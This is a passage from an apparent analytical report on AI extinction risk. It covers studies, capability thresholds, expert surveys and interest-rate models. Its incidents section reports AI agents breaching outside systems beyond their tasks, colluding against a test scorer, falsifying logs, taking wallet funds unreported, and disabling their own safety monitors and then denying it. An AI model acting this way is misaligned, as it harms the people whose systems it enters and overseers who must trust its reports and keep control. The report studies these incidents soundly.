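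RAND's list of capabilities is more useful here than its conclusions about the three methods. An AI that used some undiscovered technology would still have to act in the physical world, overcome or avoid resistance, reach isolated groups and keep itself running. Researchers can test AI systems for progress towards these abilities without knowing which method a hostile system would choose. Such tests can show that a given system is too weak to cause extinction by any method, but they can't establish how likely a much stronger system that nobody has built would be to cause it.

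### Catastrophes with survivors

An earlier, broader study, RAND (2024), assessed the risks from AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It covered events bad enough to set back civilisation worldwide, and discussed the collapse of civilisation and human extinction separately.

*Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos* concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the following decade. It expected the risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall, and the other risks to rise because of human activity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew the same division between natural and man-made hazards from the survival record. For AI, the report emphasised the uncertainty.

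The 2024 and 2025 studies can both be right about nuclear war, since a war that killed half of humanity would leave four billion survivors. Governments deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war need an answer to the 2024 study's question, because they can infer little about the number of deaths from a low risk of extinction.

A catastrophe could still lead to extinction later. The 2025 study points out that after society collapsed, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that an attacker might combine several methods. Our ancestors survived 200,000 years of natural disasters in far smaller numbers than today's, which is some reassurance about disasters of that kind. But they knew how to live without farms or factories, and war or deliberate heating had not damaged their planet. Survivors would also need to stay numerous and connected enough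 to keep their skills, which the people of Flinders Island may have failed to do.

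## Trials, tests and incidents that bear on AI causing extinction

Researchers can test only some of the steps that might lead to human extinction, such as the laboratory work behind an engineered pathogen. In 2026, AI systems broke into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to. Those incidents are evidence about the early steps towards a loss of control.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

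In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps untrained people do the practical work of making a virus. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The work used a harmless virus, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

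The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

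Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes.

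The trial was designed for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the observed rates, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore evidence against a very large effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

The models tested are also out of date. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published in August 2026, argues that newer models give many people cheap access to more of an expert's biological judgement. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, but the work was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

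Even a large effect would be more relevant to the risk of a deadly attack than to the risk of extinction, because making a known virus is only the first step in causing extinction with a pathogen.

### Thresholds for severe harm

Trials like this take too long to run before every release, so AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. Each threshold is an ability that would make severe harm much easier to cause, and companies are supposed to add stronger safeguards to a model that reaches it.

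Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop new weapons of this kind. CB-2 is closer to the extinction scenarios, because an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would probably need something worse than any known disease.

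Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, and later did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is a precaution, not a finding that either model has helped novices, and Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be sure whether a model passes. It judged that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2, and in November it came to the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable released model.

The evidence for that later verdict included an exercise in which expert teams used the model. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the verdict but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed it. Verdicts are hard to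 compare over time because Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons in May.

OpenAI's highest level for cyber attack is called Critical. Under the 2025 version of its rules, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Cyber attacks could kill people by shutting down hospitals or power stations, but they are not an obvious way to kill everyone. Skill at breaking into computers bears on extinction mainly because it would make an AI system harder to contain.

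The companies made all these decisions themselves, mostly on the basis of their own tests. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. But the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has had the power to order outside reviews of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that the trust had not used this power for the August report. One outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe.

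Safeguards can also lapse after a company has decided it needs them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The lapse does not show that any contractor misused the models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* provides some evidence of attempted misuse elsewhere. It reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons development.

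### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. An agent is an AI program that carries out a many-step task without a person directing each step. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

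METR concluded that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and that they were trying to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. These agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, and they were trying to defeat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Early coverage, including by Fortune (2026), had instead described the agents as looking for the answers to the test.

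In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained small-scale falsifications.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the activity, and their investigation did not cover earlier incidents. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR said that, apart from omissions noted in the text, no removed detail was important to its conclusions.

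The intruders obtained administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's internal machines and could have rewritten its private code. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

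Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had communicated in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they compromised one of its internal systems and caused an outage. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

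### Other incidents, and a shelved release

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* notes that in such cases, models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Such failures have therefore occurred at more than one company and in more than one test.

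By mid-October OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four from June, three of which OpenAI discovered only in August or September. One agent, asked to look up public information, entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It kept its access after its changes to the system were undone, and it did not tell the people testing it. Another agent took money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task. Kovacs (2026) writes in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that this was test currency and that the agent left the payment out of its report. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (Slashdot, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026).

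In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Tests can therefore stop a release, but a shelved model could still do harm if the company keeps using it internally. An internal model was mainly responsible for the July breach.

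More cases followed in October. One OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts meant for the company's security team. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. OpenAI admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation" and does not know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*.

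California sued OpenAI on 17 November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Even if the allegation is accurate, an episode that ends when a company stops its agents falls far short of the lasting loss of control that could lead to extinction.

### From a breach to extinction

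For misbehaviour of this kind to end in extinction, several further things would have to happen. The incidents provide evidence about only some of them:

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI system acts outside its permitted scope | Strong: repeated cases at two companies |
| It hides this from the people responsible for it | Some: falsified records, a false denial and unreported actions |
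| It keeps running where nobody can stop it | None in these incidents |
| AI systems gain lasting control over people | None |
| Everyone dies | None |

An AI system that can hide what it is doing can still be far from able to run beyond anyone's reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into another company's computers, but the models were still running on OpenAI's, so ending their runs would have stopped them. To survive a shutdown, a system would need a copy of itself elsewhere, enough computing power to run it, and a way to replace that computing power when people took it away.

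Cheating on a test does not show that an AI agent meets any of the further conditions for lasting control or extinction. To keep control, it would also have to defeat governments, companies and probably other AI systems. Extinction would then require the other capabilities on RAND's list, and either an aim that involved killing people or indifference to their survival.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the incidents should change an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose that in 2025 someone put the chance of serious unauthorised behaviour at 50 per cent. If it happened, they saw a 10 per cent chance of a lasting escape, with AI systems running beyond anyone's reach, then a 10 per cent chance of those systems gaining lasting control, and then a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Multiplying these gives 0.1 per cent. The incidents raise the first figure to 100 per cent, which only doubles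 the result, to 0.2 per cent. If the agents' skill and secrecy also persuade this person to raise the chance of a lasting escape to 30 per cent, the result is 0.6 per cent. Most of the increase comes from what the person infers about the later steps, where there is the least evidence.

People can also cause harm with AI that stays fully under their control. The biology trial and the CB thresholds concern this kind of harm. Evidence is missing on whether anyone, with or without AI, could make a pathogen able to reach and kill every group of people.

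### Early warning or contained failure

The incidents can look reassuring because Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack, and the agents seem to have been pursuing a passing score, not power or revenge. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The causes may also be fixable. According to Financiarul, Yoshua Bengio has suggested that earlier training may have rewarded cheating when the scorer failed to notice it. In one of the June cases, the AI model that graded an agent's work did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour.

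Anthropic's results suggest that training can make models less likely to break out of a test environment. The company ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

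But Mythos 5.2 and its public version said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. As with the apparent doubling in the pace of AI progress, later models will show whether the change lasts.

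An AI system can also do harm in pursuit of an innocent aim. The agents had no reason to harm Hugging Face, but attacked it because doing so seemed useful for their task. The main arguments for extinction from AI likewise don't require a system to hate people, only to have a goal that people stand in the way of. A more capable system that behaved as these agents did could do much more damage.

Containment depended partly on people outside OpenAI. Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source, and a less watchful target might have taken longer to notice. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, but METR could not establish why. OpenAI's delay in finding the June cases also means that the number of known incidents is a minimum, since the best-hidden ones are the least likely to have been found.

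The incidents are therefore more a warning about oversight than about extinction. They show that current agents sometimes break rules and hide it, and that their developers may take months to notice. Constantin reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low in August and kept it there for Mythos 5.2. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine which training runs encouraged such behaviour, whether the planned fixes address the cause, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The last question bears most directly on extinction, and no published investigation has answered it.

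## Surveys and forecasts of both outcomes

The percentages in public debate come from surveys, forecasting tournaments and interviews. No experiment or incident gives a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Few of the questions are about extinction alone, and those closest to a singularity are about the abilities of machines or the pace of AI progress. Two similar percentages may therefore be responses to very different questions.

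### AI researchers on extinction or disempowerment

The best-known figure comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

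For the main question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. A few very high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. For example, answers of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 60 per cent have a median of 10 and a mean of about 18.

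This question combines extinction and disempowerment, so the survey's 10 per cent is a figure for existential catastrophe. The figure for extinction alone would be lower unless respondents thought disempowerment very unlikely. Someone who answers 10 per cent and thinks disempowerment is three times as likely as extinction puts extinction at 2.5 per cent, while someone else might give the same answer with only extinction in mind. The combined figure could be much higher than the figure for extinction alone, since loss of control was much more common than extinction in Freitas-Groff's comparisons.

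The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent a year later, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The doubling may overstate the change in researchers' concern, because people favour round numbers and a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If a few in every hundred had answered 5 per cent instead, that combined median would have fallen below 10.

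Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round may have been biased towards an alarmist view. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. Nine in ten people contacted did not answer, so their views matter a great deal. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023, which is somewhat reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been keener to reply. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

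Most AI researchers seem to worry more about other problems than about extinction. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, according to Portfolio. The AI Impacts respondents were also more worried about nearer problems. For the next thirty years, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. These results are compatible with a median estimate of 10 per cent, because someone can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about a likelier but less serious problem.

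### When machines could do all human work

AI Impacts also asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave it an even chance of arriving by 2042. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts isn't sure why the dates are 56 years apart, though it thinks the definitions and wording contribute. Whatever the reason, neither date can be a precise measure of what researchers expect.

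The trend over time is more informative, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the questions from earlier rounds. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an older pattern in which forecasters consistently placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts' surveys don't fit this pattern, because the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 24. But most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, so it may be a response to one surprise.

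*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of the same panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. In spring 2026 the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050. The definition is demanding, because the AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

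In an earlier round, the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Such a technology would change daily life greatly, as electricity did, but past experience might still be a useful guide. Portfolio reports that the median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and that the public expects even less than the experts on 71 per cent of the questions.

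### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of researchers from 2012 and 2013. Respondents assumed that human-level machine intelligence already existed, then estimated the probability that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence, who had chosen to work on human-level AI, gave higher probabilities (15 and 90 per cent) than a group of the most-cited AI researchers (5 and 50 per cent).

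*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of a newer question that is closer to what companies can measure. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent. Superforecasters, people who have predicted ordinary events unusually well, gave 8 per cent. In scenarios where AI outperformed people on research projects lasting a month, their estimate rose to 18 per cent.

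Making six years of progress in two is a threefold speed-up, much less than making years of progress in months. An intelligence explosion over the same period would include such a speed-up, so anyone who accepts these figures should consider an explosion no more likely. The forecasters answered before METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and some of them might give higher figures today.

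For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would get better at programming and mathematics and eventually at developing AI, but disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, which is a reason to give weight to their views, but they also chose to join companies that are trying to build AI that can develop AI, so they may have expected rapid progress before they joined.

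Cybernews, a technology publication, put similar questions to 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2 per cent said that recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years. Under the survey's definition, the process can continue with little human involvement. The claim that it already exists is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's researchers told METR in the same season, that progress still came mainly from people using AI as an assistant. Many respondents may have had a looser definition in mind.

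The researchers also considered whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of those who answered, 30.4 per cent found this very plausible and 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible. So few people responded that chance could move the first figure by about nine points either way. A major risk to humanity also need not mean extinction. Nearly half of respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and almost 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

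### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists and superforecasters together to see whether discussion would narrow their differences over human extinction. It counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. IDM, an Australian trade magazine, gives the tournament's figure for extinction from AI this century as about 3 per cent, which was the specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that:

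| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

The tournament's participants worked in teams for several months, exchanged arguments and had incentives to persuade one another, but their views on AI hardly changed. They mostly had the same facts, but they disagreed about how much to trust a chain of reasoning about machines that didn't exist yet, compared with humanity's long record of surviving and adapting. Nothing that could happen during the tournament would settle this disagreement.

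Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks.

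These errors weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' low figure for AI on their record alone, which they earned mostly by forecasting elections, wars and economic data. But the errors don't show that the specialists were right about extinction, because someone can be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that people would survive it. The institute found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the groups on the questions it could check.

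### Catastrophe in the MIT study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds late in 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see their peers' reasoning and revise their own answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practice continued. Axios reports that dangerous AI capabilities came highest, at 21.5 per cent.

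But the study's threshold for catastrophe was far below extinction. An event would qualify if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or, as IDM adds, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. One of the risks above 10 per cent was inequality and unemployment, which could easily cost that much without killing anyone.

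The study is more useful for comparing policies. When the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical measures against the risks, the number of risks above 10 per cent fell from 18 to five. Those five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The experts evidently thought much of the danger depended on what people did about it. However, each expert saw the others' reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 272 independent judgements would be.

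### Ten per cent within a decade

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led several well-known researchers to give their own estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human values, put it at more than 10 per cent within ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* He also said that the risk from present models is low, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton says that 10 per cent within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it.

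Paul Christiano, another long-standing AI safety researcher, gave no percentage. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control could leave people alive.

The time limit makes these statements much stronger than they first appear. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54 per cent. That conclusion would not follow if most of the danger fell in the next few years, with people either dying out or learning to control the machines. Hinton gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent on CNN in August, but added that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

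Other people's estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. Axios lists Elon Musk at about 20 per cent, Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent. Such figures are called p(doom), but some people use the term for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who founded AMI Labs, agrees that any figure is a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

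The Los Angeles Times reports that optimists expect people to find and fix problems as they appear, as they have with earlier dangers, and think any AI would still depend on humans to build and control things in the physical world. The first argument assumes that people will still be able to fix problems after the first serious failure. The second resembles RAND's point that an AI would have to survive without people to maintain it, and would be weaker if robots could do that work.

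After Coxon resigned, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated it at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that safety staff are over-represented.

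Some cynics think company staff exaggerate the danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors. That motive poorly explains statements by people who have left the companies, or by an employee like Nanda, who says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. But their sincerity isn't evidence that they are right, and people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

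The public was worried too. The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that a majority in every country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. On average, 12 per cent thought this would almost certainly happen, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. The poll took place within a week of the warnings, and it is better evidence of how worried people were than of how likely extinction is.

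### Comparing the figures

The headline figures differ in what they predict as well as in who gave them:

| Outcome | Time limit | Group and date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, because of AI | 2100 | Specialists, 2022 | Median 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, because of AI | 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Median 0.38% |
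| Extinction from AI | Ten years | Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% |
| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm | 2030 | MIT panel, late 2025 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | None | AI researchers, December 2024 | Even chance by 2042 |
| Machines able to take over every occupation | None | AI researchers, December 2024 | Even chance by 2098 |
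| Artificial general intelligence that most of the panel recognises | 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | 80%; median year 2050 if it happens |
| Six years of AI progress in two | Next few years | AI forecasting experts | Median 20% |
| Six years of AI progress in two | Next few years | Superforecasters | Median 8% |

Averaging the extinction percentages would make no sense, because the rows describe different events over different periods. Even within a row, the result can depend as much on who is asked as on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted AI Impacts' 2023 question for the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the audience's median answer was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Two years of AI progress, an added reference to "unimpeded"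 development and a choice of ranges instead of free answers may all have contributed to the difference. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI and existential risk.

Asking more respondents also does not help if they all draw on the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The 10% figure matches the surveyed researchers' latest median but does not independently confirm it, because language models learn from text people have written, including years of argument about AI risk and the results of earlier surveys.

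Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether they were right. Nobody has had such feedback on forecasts of human extinction, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to learn from it. We would also learn little from surviving to 2100, because survival is the likely outcome under both a 0.4 per cent and a 10 per cent forecast of extinction by then.

Forecasts about the next few years can soon be checked, and the results can show who understands how fast AI is improving. But nobody has shown that people who make accurate short-term forecasts are also better at predicting whether machines would kill everyone.

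## Economic models and market prices that weigh growth against extinction

Unlike people who answer surveys about AI, investors lose money if they are wrong, so several economists have looked at interest rates for signs that investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The economist Charles Jones has studied the related question of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

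### Why both outcomes should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI either to make people much richer or to kill everyone. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save at all. In both cases people offer fewer loans, so borrowers have to pay more. In its simplest form the rule is:

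real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + aversion × growth

Impatience is how much people prefer consumption now simply because it comes sooner. Aversion measures how much they dislike having plenty at one time and little at another. With impatience at 1 per cent, the rule gives these rates:

| What investors expect | Rate if aversion is 1 | Rate if aversion is 2 |
|---|---|---|
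| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth, 1% yearly extinction risk | 4% | 6% |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 11% | 21% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 31% | 61% |

With aversion at 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 per cent adds 8 percentage points to real interest rates, while a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction adds only 1. The test is therefore much better at detecting expectations of explosive growth than fear of extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years is roughly 1 per cent a year, so it would add about a point even if every investor shared it. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by 2100 would add about 0.005 points. American ten-year real rates rose by more than two points in 2022, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, and a change of that size could easily hide either effect.

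### Whether rates follow growth and mortality

To test the growth part of the rule, Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries and inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher over the next ten years, real rates were typically about half a point higher. At that ratio, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 per cent would add about 4 points to real rates, half the 8 points that the rule gives with aversion at 1.

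Rates are linked to expected growth, but only loosely. Expected growth explained at most 27 per cent of the variation in rates, and only 1 per cent in some versions of the test. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, to avoid outliers. Nobody has data on how rates respond to an expected jump of 8 points.

Their evidence on mortality mostly concerns risks to individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on shared dangers is weaker. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people saved less where they feared nuclear war more, but the paper reports the opposite pattern for the United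 States.

In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022 and about 2 per cent for most of 2025. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Real rates do not appear to have jumped by several points by late 2026. If the rule holds, investors as a group do not expect explosive growth to last for much of the next ten years.

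### What bonds did when new models came out

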